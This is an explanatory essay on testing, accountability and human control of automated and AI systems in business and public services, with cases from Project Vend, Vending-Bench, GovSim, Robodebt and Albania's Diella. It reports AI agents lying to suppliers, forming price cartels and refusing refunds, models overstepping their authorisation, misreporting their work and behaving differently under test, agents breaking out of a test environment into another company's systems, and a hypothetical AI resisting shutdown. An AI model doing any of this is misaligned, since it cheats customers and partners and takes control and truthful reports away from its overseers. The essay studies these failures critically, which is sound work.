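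In the terms used for the grid, Google's system works under supervision, and it has eight built-in safeguards. For instance, the system discards any action in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against constraints the operators wrote. The data centre's own control system then checks each instruction again. Operators can switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time.

The savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Google had deliberately kept the system within a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range later. The difference between the earlier 40% and this 30% doesn't measure how much that caution reduced savings, because the later figure covers several data centres and compares them with their own past. Such a comparison is also weaker evidence than switching the system on and off, since the weather and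 the equipment change over nine months. All these figures come from the company.

An operator praised the system because "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does." That is an advantage, but it also means that by its ninth month the system differs from the version that passed the tests before launch.

DeepMind and Google later tried the approach in other buildings with Trane, a maker of building controls. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at another. DeepMind had warned in 2016 that a model tuned to one data centre might not suit another. An owner should therefore expect to repeat the trial in each building and should not budget for the 30% saving achieved elsewhere.

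### Project Vend, a shop in an office

A cooling system has a few clear measures of success. The success of a business is much harder to measure, and AI agents have been slower to earn authority in running one.

In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the goods, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers in the office chat. Anthropic's partner, the testing company Andon Labs, restocked the shelves.

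Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced the end of discount codes, then offered them again within days. For a while it also claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer, and Anthropic could not fully explain why.

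Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) judged that its agents were "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It also made Claudius follow procedures, such as researching a price and a delivery time before quoting them. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. Anthropic counted the procedures among its most effective changes.

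A second agent, appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Before an organisation lets one agent check another, it should test whether the checker catches the other agent's errors.

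The better results also depended on people. Claudius still couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person always checked its purchases. Staff stopped it from signing an onion futures contract, which a 1958 US law forbids. They also stopped it from hiring a security guard at $10 an hour, because it had no authority to hire and the wage was below California's minimum. Anthropic's profit figures therefore don't show how the shop would have done without this help.

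Claudius did badly with new customers when Anthropic handed it over to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who tested the arrangements from both phases. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent started with $1,000, bought a games console, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Anthropic's own staff had by then grown tired of pressing for bargains, which had helped the shop's results, whereas the reporters were trying to make the agent fail.

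### Vending-Bench, where profit and conduct differ

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end.

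Scores have risen quickly. Early in 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged about $8,000. By September GPT-6 Astra averaged almost twice as much. That is still far below the more than $60,000 that a good strategy would earn, according to an estimate published with the benchmark.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also examined how the models made their money. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had clearly made the number up on purpose.

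| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against competitors |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

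In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged those lower amounts. A buyer who judged the model only by its balance would have missed this. The model that never lied earned the most, so the table doesn't support the idea that an agent has to cheat to be profitable.

Andon Labs had told the models that it would judge them solely on their bank balance. In the models' defense, they did what the instructions rewarded, and nobody lost real money. But a careless employer could easily give an agent the same instruction, so it is safer to test how an agent behaves under the instructions it will have at work.

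The order of the models is less certain than it looks in the table. Andon Labs gives a margin of error of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5, which is more than Opus 5's lead over Opus 5.5. Running a simulated year also costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol, and subtracting these fees reduces Astra's lead over Sol from about $1,090 to $380.

### Real shops, with rent and staff

The simulation leaves out most of the costs of a real shop. In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card to set up and run a boutique in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The rent alone comes to $270,000, well over the agent's budget.

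Luna chose the stock and hired two people, but scheduled nobody for the opening day and had to find someone at the last minute. It also failed to tell applicants at the start of their interviews that an AI would be their boss, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). People helped with the lease and the permits. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay whatever Luna decides, which is a sensible limit for a trial that involves people's livelihoods.

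By September a visitor had found that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French article, reports that a café in Stockholm run by the company's agents also lost money at first, because of rent and wages, and that both businesses improved with newer models. Also in September, while its own shop was still doing badly, Andon Labs opened Pion, its platform for AI-run companies, to outsiders as a research preview with a waiting list.

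The newest trial used real money and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Andon Labs gave three models five businesses each on 30 November, with $1,000 per business. All 15 businesses lost money. The figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales and losses of about $2,700. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

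A business that did nothing would have won, because it would have lost no money. Seventy-seven hours is also far too short to judge a new company, and most people would probably have lost money too. A fairer trial would last several months and give people the same budget and rules.

User satisfaction is also weak evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic let agents buy and sell goods for 69 of its employees, in 186 deals worth about $4,000. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that some versions of the agents got clearly better prices than others, and that the participants could not tell the difference.

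### Agents that share a lake

An agent running a shop mostly hurts its own business when it makes mistakes, but agents that share a resource can ruin it for everyone. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Piatti and colleagues, introduced a simulation called GovSim to study this. Its agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each month they privately decide how much to take, and then they talk. A run lasts 12 months unless the resource collapses first.

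In the fishery, the lake holds at most 100 tonnes, and the fish left after the harvest double by the next month. The group can therefore take half the stock without shrinking it:

sustainable harvest f(t) = h(t) / 2

where h(t) is the stock at the start of month t. With a full lake and five agents, each can take 10 tonnes. If each takes 12, the total is 60 and the remaining 40 tonnes grow to 80. After another harvest of 60, the last 20 grow to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake. A small excess by everyone is enough.

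Most of the models failed to sustain the resource, and the best succeeded in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when a prompt made them consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated the main experiments and also found that large models could sustain the resource, while smaller ones failed without that prompt.

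*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same simulation but varies how the agents relate to one another, for example by linking five of them in a chain or around a single centre. Every agent in a team runs on the same model, so a difference in ability can't explain why one defers to another. The paper measures inequality as well as survival, and a fishery manager should want both measures, because a lake can stay full of fish while one agent takes nearly all the catch.

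These experiments used models such as GPT-4.1, which are well behind those of late 2026, so current agents may do better. But better cooperation can also do harm. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes competing agents that began coordinating their prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. The trial's rules have to specify which agreements are allowed, because shopkeepers who agree to charge more harm their customers, even though a similar agreement among fishers to take less would protect the lake.

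### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system completes n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total.

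| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,000 years for a storm barrier that closes once a decade |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 14 months for an office making ten purchases each working day |
| 1 in 25,000 | 75,000 | 30 years for the same office |

The purchasing machine with a capped loss stopped being cheaper than people at the last figure. No office will test for 30 years, so offices have to rely on the cap. Small trials are weak evidence of safety, since even if six runs of a simulated business all avoided bankruptcy, the true bankruptcy rate could still be 39% (calculated with the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for so few runs).

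The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the work to come. Google's cooling system makes 288 decisions a day, so it passes 3,000 in less than 11 days. Those decisions might all fall in one mild fortnight, with the same equipment in working order. In testing whether the system copes with heatwaves, each heatwave counts as one trial, however many decisions the system makes during it.

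Rare events are the hardest to test in a trial. If a certain kind of storm comes on one day in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 days will include about three. A system that handled all three could still fail in 60% of such storms. Engineers can and should simulate thousands more, but the reliability of those results depends on how realistic the simulated storms are.

Conditions may also change after the trial. Suppose 1% of next year's benefit claims come from a group that was absent from the test, and the system gets 20% of those wrong. Even if it makes no other mistakes, it will fail in 0.2% of all cases, or 1 in 500, although its clean trial record seemed to indicate a rate of 1 in 1,000. If people can gain from a failure, the rate isn't fixed, because they look for the weakness and use it repeatedly, as they did with Claudius in the newsroom.

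A new version of the software resets the count to zero, because neither good nor bad conduct carries over reliably from one version to the next. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, which GPT-6 Astra had not done, while the collusion seen in Opus 5 was absent from Opus 5.5. An office that rents a model should require the provider to give notice before any change, and should run the new version alongside the old one before switching.

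### Staying within authority

An agent can be very good at its job and still do things that nobody authorised. Competence may make this more likely, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle will seldom get far enough to break a rule. Competence and obedience to restrictions therefore need separate tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists its tests of whether the model obeys restrictions under their own heading.

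In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it also misreported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, but that it carried on without asking permission and sometimes used outside services when this could be unsafe. Tests that measured only task completion would have shown an improvement.

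The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had the problem too. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that it sometimes took actions it had judged to be outside its permitted scope, though in simulations and without OpenAI's usual safeguards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also reported a series of incidents that year in which models under test gained access to other organisations' online platforms.

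OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's finding that the new model did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The new model also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, good test results are weaker evidence that it will behave well at work.

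Before an organisation lets an agent act, it can run its own test of whether the agent stays within its authority. The easiest way to finish the test tasks must lie outside the agent's permission. For example, a purchasing agent might find that the only pump in stock costs €200 more than it may spend. Three thousand purchases that never come near the limit would not show whether the agent would respect it.

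Testers should count needless questions as well as breaches. An agent that asks about everything never exceeds its authority, but it leaves staff with most of the work. Suppose agent A finishes 92% of its tasks and breaks a limit in 9 of 300 tasks that tempt it to, while agent B finishes 84%, breaks none and asks more often. A should stay at the advice stage, however much money it would have earned. B is the better candidate for the next stage, although a clean record over 300 tasks shows only that its breach rate on such tasks is probably below about 1 in 100.

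Evidence of breaches must come from the bank's or the equipment's own records, because an agent's report may omit the breaches.

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI suggests developers tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to ask before an irreversible or destructive action, or when the scope of the task changes substantially. This is a reasonable way to divide the work and can spare staff many pointless questions, but the model has to judge whether an action is reversible. A water company would do better to list the irreversible actions itself, such as draining a reservoir, and require approval for each.

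## Make someone answerable for the results

Even a system that has passed every trial will sometimes do harm, and the people it harms need someone to turn to. Accountability means that an identified person or body must explain the decision, face sanctions for making it badly and repair the harm. An insurer's payment or a minister's apology on its own provides only part of this.

### How accountability gets lost

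Suppose a learned controller floods a field. The supplier trained it on old weather data, a consultant set the alarm too high, a manager bought it without asking about floods, and a technician postponed checking a gauge. Each can truthfully say that the flood would not have happened without the others. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, called the difficulty of assigning responsibility in such cases the problem of many hands.

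Opaque software makes the problem worse. Unless someone can reconstruct why the controller opened the gate, nobody can tell whether the training data or the alarm setting mattered more, and each contributor can plausibly blame another.

The blame then tends to fall on whoever was closest. Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. After the Uber test car's fatal crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, although investigators faulted both. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

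In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Htin describes a similar trap for social workers who use predictive software. People accuse them of ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a tragedy follows, and of enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

### Whether learned systems create a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines create a problem that better records would not solve. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew enough about what would happen and had enough control over it. A machine that keeps learning follows rules that no person wrote, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it. The machine can't be responsible either, so nobody is responsible for some of the harm it does. Matthias concluded that society must either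 give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

Critics can reject the first step as too strict. A dog owner can't predict when her dog will bite, but she is responsible if she knew it was dangerous and left the gate open. By the same reasoning, a company that releases a machine it can't predict is responsible for taking that risk.

A case from July 2026 supports the critics. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed. But *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) points out that OpenAI had told the agents to pursue advanced exploitation, made them less likely to refuse and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben thinks people who say the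 model "went rogue" are looking for accountability in the wrong place.

Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) makes a different objection, that responsibility involves more than deserving blame. People can still demand an explanation, and change or withdraw the machine, even if nobody behaved badly. John Danaher goes further and argues that a gap can be welcome, because some choices are tragic whichever way they go and a machine can spare people the burden of making them. That might comfort an official who has to decide which town loses its water, but the town's residents still need someone to explain the decision.

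Matthias's argument is partly right, because several people can each take reasonable care and still produce a harmful system together, and it would be unfair to punish any of them. But a duty to repair the harm doesn't depend on blame. An organisation can accept that duty before it switches the system on, so that the victim doesn't have to wait for a court to decide who was to blame.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for keeping people responsible. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to people. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. A manager who signs the purchase order without understanding the controller doesn't satisfy the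 tracing condition. An organisation can check this by asking the person responsible what the system would do if a gauge stuck and who would suffer, and the system isn't ready to run if nobody on site can answer.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Matthias's argument doesn't apply to Australia's Robodebt scheme, because the scheme used a fixed rule that its designers could understand, but accountability still failed. Between 2015 and 2019 the scheme demanded that hundreds of thousands of people repay welfare benefits, often when they owed nothing.

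Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains how the scheme replaced those earnings with an average. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year. If the average was higher than the income the person had declared for a fortnight, the department asked them to prove the declaration was correct, and demanded money back if they couldn't.

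Take someone who earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the second half. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. (The real rates were more complicated.) For incomes between A$100 and A$1,100:

benefit due = 500 − 0.5 × (income − 100)

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
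|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | A$50 |
| False debt | A$0 | A$450 |

Although this person had declared every dollar correctly, the false debt comes to A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to A$6,435.

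She earned A$26,000 that year, the same as someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it, so only payslips or the employer's records could tell them apart. If the employer had reported exact dates, the system would have spread her pay over the 13 fortnights she worked and found no debt, but employers only had to report the financial year. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the later Royal Commission into it, notes on Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to suffer from averaging, since the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

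Before Robodebt, tax data prompted only about 20,000 reviews a year, and an officer checked each file and could ask the employer for details. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. Recipients now had to do the checking, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). They had to account for earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would reply online. In the pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. When someone did not respond, the scheme averaged their income.

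### The warnings officials received

The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) shows that officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 their department's own analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand, and further warnings followed.

| Date | Warning | What officials did |
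|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Removed averaging from the description that went to Cabinet, but kept it in the scheme |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about the scheme's legal basis | Withheld the 2014 advice at first, then sent it with a false explanation |
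| March 2017 | A tribunal member ruled that averaging was unlawful | Did not appeal, and kept averaging other people's income |
| Mid-2017 | The consultancy PwC had almost finished a critical report | Never took delivery of it |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible | Left the advice in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income alone could not prove a debt | Stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

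Australia had an ombudsman, a tribunal, in-house lawyers and outside advisers, but the scheme still ran for about four years. The Ombudsman depended on documents that the departments chose to send. The tribunal could cancel a person's debt but did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients couldn't learn that they might win too.

The Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme* reports that the Royal Commission heard from the mothers of young men who had died by suicide after receiving debts. The Commission was confident there had been other such tragedies.

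### What Australia repaid, and who faced sanctions

In 2020 the government promised to refund the money it had collected on averaged debts and to cancel the rest. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each. The Royal Commission also reports that A$1.751 billion in debts was written off. The two figures probably overlap, because The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* gives A$1.76 billion for cancelled and refunded debts together.

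Compensation took longer. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a first settlement of the class action, for A$112 million. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest, with legal costs included. The claimants' lawyers later appealed. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a second settlement, which adds A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

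The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Most of that is money the government was never owed. The two settlements come to about A$660 million. The scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion, but according to Eureka Street it had cost the government A$565.2 million by the time the Royal Commission reported in 2023.

The second settlement also required group members to register for compensation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a deadline of 6 March 2026, though the court later accepted registrations until May. A court needs to know whom to pay, but people who missed the original debt letters may well have missed this notice too. Those who chose an individual assessment can expect payments to begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped relying on averaging alone.

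Few people have faced personal consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. It found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corruption, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the scheme's development. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Some of what people admitted to the investigators can't be used in a criminal trial.

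Cassandra Goldie, who leads the Australian Council of Social Service, said after the second settlement was announced that the people who designed and authorised the scheme had not been held accountable. A corruption inquiry could not fully settle the matter, because an official can do great damage through carelessness without being corrupt. The Royal Commission recommended changing the law so that heads of agencies could face disciplinary findings after they leave.

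### Michigan's unemployment system

Michigan made similar mistakes with MiDAS, a system its unemployment agency introduced in 2013. MiDAS looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported, and it could spread a worker's earnings evenly over weeks they had not worked. It then sent an online questionnaire, often to an account the person no longer used. If the person didn't reply in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud without human review. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

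The agency later reviewed about 22,000 fully automated fraud findings and reversed 93% of them. In 2022 the state's highest court allowed claimants to seek damages for a breach of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. MiDAS produced accusations of dishonesty as well as demands for money, whereas Robodebt produced only the demands. Both systems treated a failure to reply as evidence against the person. An office can avoid that mistake, whatever software it uses, by requiring proof before it takes someone's money.

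### A procedure for an irrigation district

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) advised the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to seek review, a plain explanation of how the process works, and published rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. It also proposed standards for documenting important decisions and a body to audit automated systems.

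An organisation can adopt most of this without waiting for a new law. The table applies six requirements to a fictional irrigation district, where a program rations water among the farms and opens their irrigation gates.

| Requirement | The district's arrangement | What happened in Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner who can stop the system | The operations manager, or a named deputy at night, can switch all gates to a fixed weekly timetable without asking anyone | Two departments shared the scheme, and neither stopped it when lawyers objected |
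| Records | The district keeps every gauge reading, the software version, the rule applied, and each override with a name, reason and expiry time, for seven years | Officials left critical legal advice in draft |
| Reasons | Each farmer receives the total supply, her share, her meter reading and the calculation | Debt notices did not explain the calculation |
| Appeal | A water officer replies within 24 hours and can reopen a gate. A panel that had no part in running the system hears further appeals within two weeks | Tribunal members cancelled individual debts, but the department kept using the method |
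| Compensation | The district delivers missing water within three days, or pays for the lost crop from a reserve fund, without requiring proof of fault | Recipients waited years and had to bring a class action |
| Independent audit | An outside hydrologist recalculates 200 random rations a year, tests the stop switch and reports to a public meeting of farmers | The Ombudsman relied on what the departments sent |

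Suppose a farm has a right to 300 units of water and everyone must take a 40% cut, so its ration is 180. The meter sticks and records 90 units that never arrived, so the program closes the gate when the farm has received only half its ration. The farmer sees the 90 units in the message she receives and calls the water officer, who compares the meter with the record of when the gate was open. He reopens the gate that afternoon and enters an override that expires in a week, and a technician must replace the meter before then. Staff then check every other meter of the same model, because the fault may have cut off farmers who haven't complained.

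That last step matters most for a public body. Since one software fault can spoil many decisions, a successful appeal should prompt a search for others affected by the same fault. The Royal Commission recommended a system for identifying tribunal decisions with wider legal significance and bringing them to senior officials' attention.

The named owner could easily become a new crumple zone. If the district's board refuses to pay for a second gauge and then dismisses the manager after a flood, the manager takes the blame for the board's decision. The manager therefore needs a budget, the power to stop the system and the information to judge it, and the board has to answer for any safeguard it refuses to fund. The district should also record the owner's name in a register and update it when people leave. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) considers an extreme case in which software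 keeps making contracts and payments after the record of its owner is lost.

If the hydrologist audits 200 rations and finds no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 1.5%, which could still mean several wrong deliveries a month in a large district. She also needs to recalculate the rations with her own tools, because an audit that relied on the supplier's software could repeat the supplier's mistake. DeBardeleben argues that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it.

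If the district pays without proof of fault, some farmers may blame the program for crops that failed for other reasons. The district's records can help expose false claims. It is still fairer for the district to carry this risk, because it chose the system and can inspect it, while the farmer can't.

### What the EU's product liability law covers

If the district won't pay, the farmer may have to sue. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage from a defect even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. Manufacturers can also be liable for faulty updates or for failing to supply the updates a product needs to stay safe.

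The directive makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its link to the damage once the victim has shown that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove what the court has presumed.

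However, the directive covers fewer losses than its name suggests.

| Harm from defective software | Can the victim claim from the manufacturer under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A gate opens by mistake and injures someone or floods their home | Yes |
| A farm's commercial crop dies because a gate stays shut | No, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes |
| A benefits office demands money that a claimant doesn't owe | No, because it excludes purely financial loss |

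These exclusions leave much of resource management outside the directive. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to prove fault in other claims involving AI, but abandoned it in 2025. The farmer and the claimant therefore depend on contracts, public law and national rules on negligence.

### Negligence when the overseer could not have stepped in

Someone is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care. US courts sometimes use a test named after Judge Learned Hand, which has the same form as the test for whether a benefits office should pay for human review. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

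B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. Htin argues that the test fails when an overseer has to check something people can't perceive. If a hospital buys software to detect tumours that doctors can't see, a doctor can't confirm its findings by looking harder. B is then practically infinite, so the overseer isn't negligent. The victim is still injured, but nobody has to compensate them if courts conclude that no precaution was possible.

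The difficulty is smaller if a court considers everything the organisation could have done. Suppose a district's faulty gate controller would cause a €400,000 flood once in 50 years, an expected loss of €8,000 a year. The gate opens too fast for an operator watching it to prevent the flood. An independent level sensor that shuts the gate would cost €3,000 a year and prevent nine floods in ten, saving an expected €7,200 a year. A court could find the district negligent for not installing the sensor and clear the operator.

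Htin would require the organisation that uses the system to design the overseer's job around what people can do, and to train the overseer for the system's failures. The developer would have to show that the system is robust. If the system caused an unexplained harm, a court would presume the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognised standard. Both the organisation and the developer would have to monitor the system and report serious failures.

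This would help victims who can't see inside the software. The standard is the weak point, because a developer could complete all the paperwork and still sell a bad controller. Htin prefers negligence to strict liability, under which a company pays regardless of fault, because he fears strict liability would discourage innovation and open-source development. But the EU directive, one of his examples of a presumption that helps victims, is itself a form of strict liability. Strict liability also suits cases where many people each took reasonable care, since the victim doesn't have to prove anyone was careless.

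Some people think that making the organisation liable is enough, as it is for autopilots and medical devices. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but argues that liability has to lead to preventive controls and good records before the system acts. Otherwise, liability matters mainly after the damage is done. Insurance could help if the insurer charges a district more for a gate without an independent sensor.

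### Diella, Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a cabinet member responsible for public procurement. He promised it would make tenders free of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people get official documents. The national information agency, AKSHI, had developed it with Microsoft.

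Diella appeared in a video speech to parliament that month, while opposition members protested. Rama said that decisions on tenders would move to Diella step by step, and he later announced 83 digital assistants for his party's members of parliament. By the end of 2025 the government had not shown that Diella had awarded any contract on its own, so there was no evidence about whether it reduced corruption.

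Diella is not legally a minister, because Albania's constitution reserves that office for people eligible for parliament, which means adult citizens. The president's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", so he answers for it politically.

Any of the people who write the tender criteria, choose the data or control the software might be corrupt, though supporters can fairly say that the software itself doesn't take bribes or favor relatives. In December 2025 a court placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged tenders. The allegations concern the agency's own contracts, not Diella, but they show why bidders need to know who controls the system.

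Diella also can't meet the definition of accountability. It could produce an explanation, but it has no salary to lose, can't go to prison and owns nothing it could use to compensate a company it wrongly excluded. Engineers might one day build a system that cares about keeping its position and would therefore respond to the threat of dismissal, but DeBardeleben warns that such a system might hide its mistakes or resist being switched off.

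Albania could use software to check bids for signs of collusion and still have a named official sign each award and give reasons for it. A company that loses a tender unfairly can complain to Albania's Public Procurement Commission and then sue the public authority that ran the tender, whatever title the government gives the software.

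## Keep the ability to take control back

The operations manager of the fictional irrigation district may stop the rationing program at any time, but that right is useful only while the district can manage without the program. Suppose the staff who knew how to set the gates have retired, and the backup weekly timetable was written before half the farms changed their crops. She would then probably leave a faulty program running, because stopping it could ruin more fields.

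Organisations usually lose the ability to run their own service slowly and without deciding to, as staff retire or get out of practice, or as a supplier becomes the only one who understands the equipment. Managers can easily miss the loss until they need to take over.

### How people lose the skill

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* argues that operators who only watch a computer run a plant get out of practice. Yet they usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than running a healthy plant. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of an automated plant learned the job by hand, before the computers arrived, and that their successors won't have had that chance. A plant can therefore run well for years on the first supervisors' skills after its managers have stopped paying for such training.

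On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, which they had not trained to do. They stalled an aircraft whose engines and controls still worked, and all 228 people on board died.

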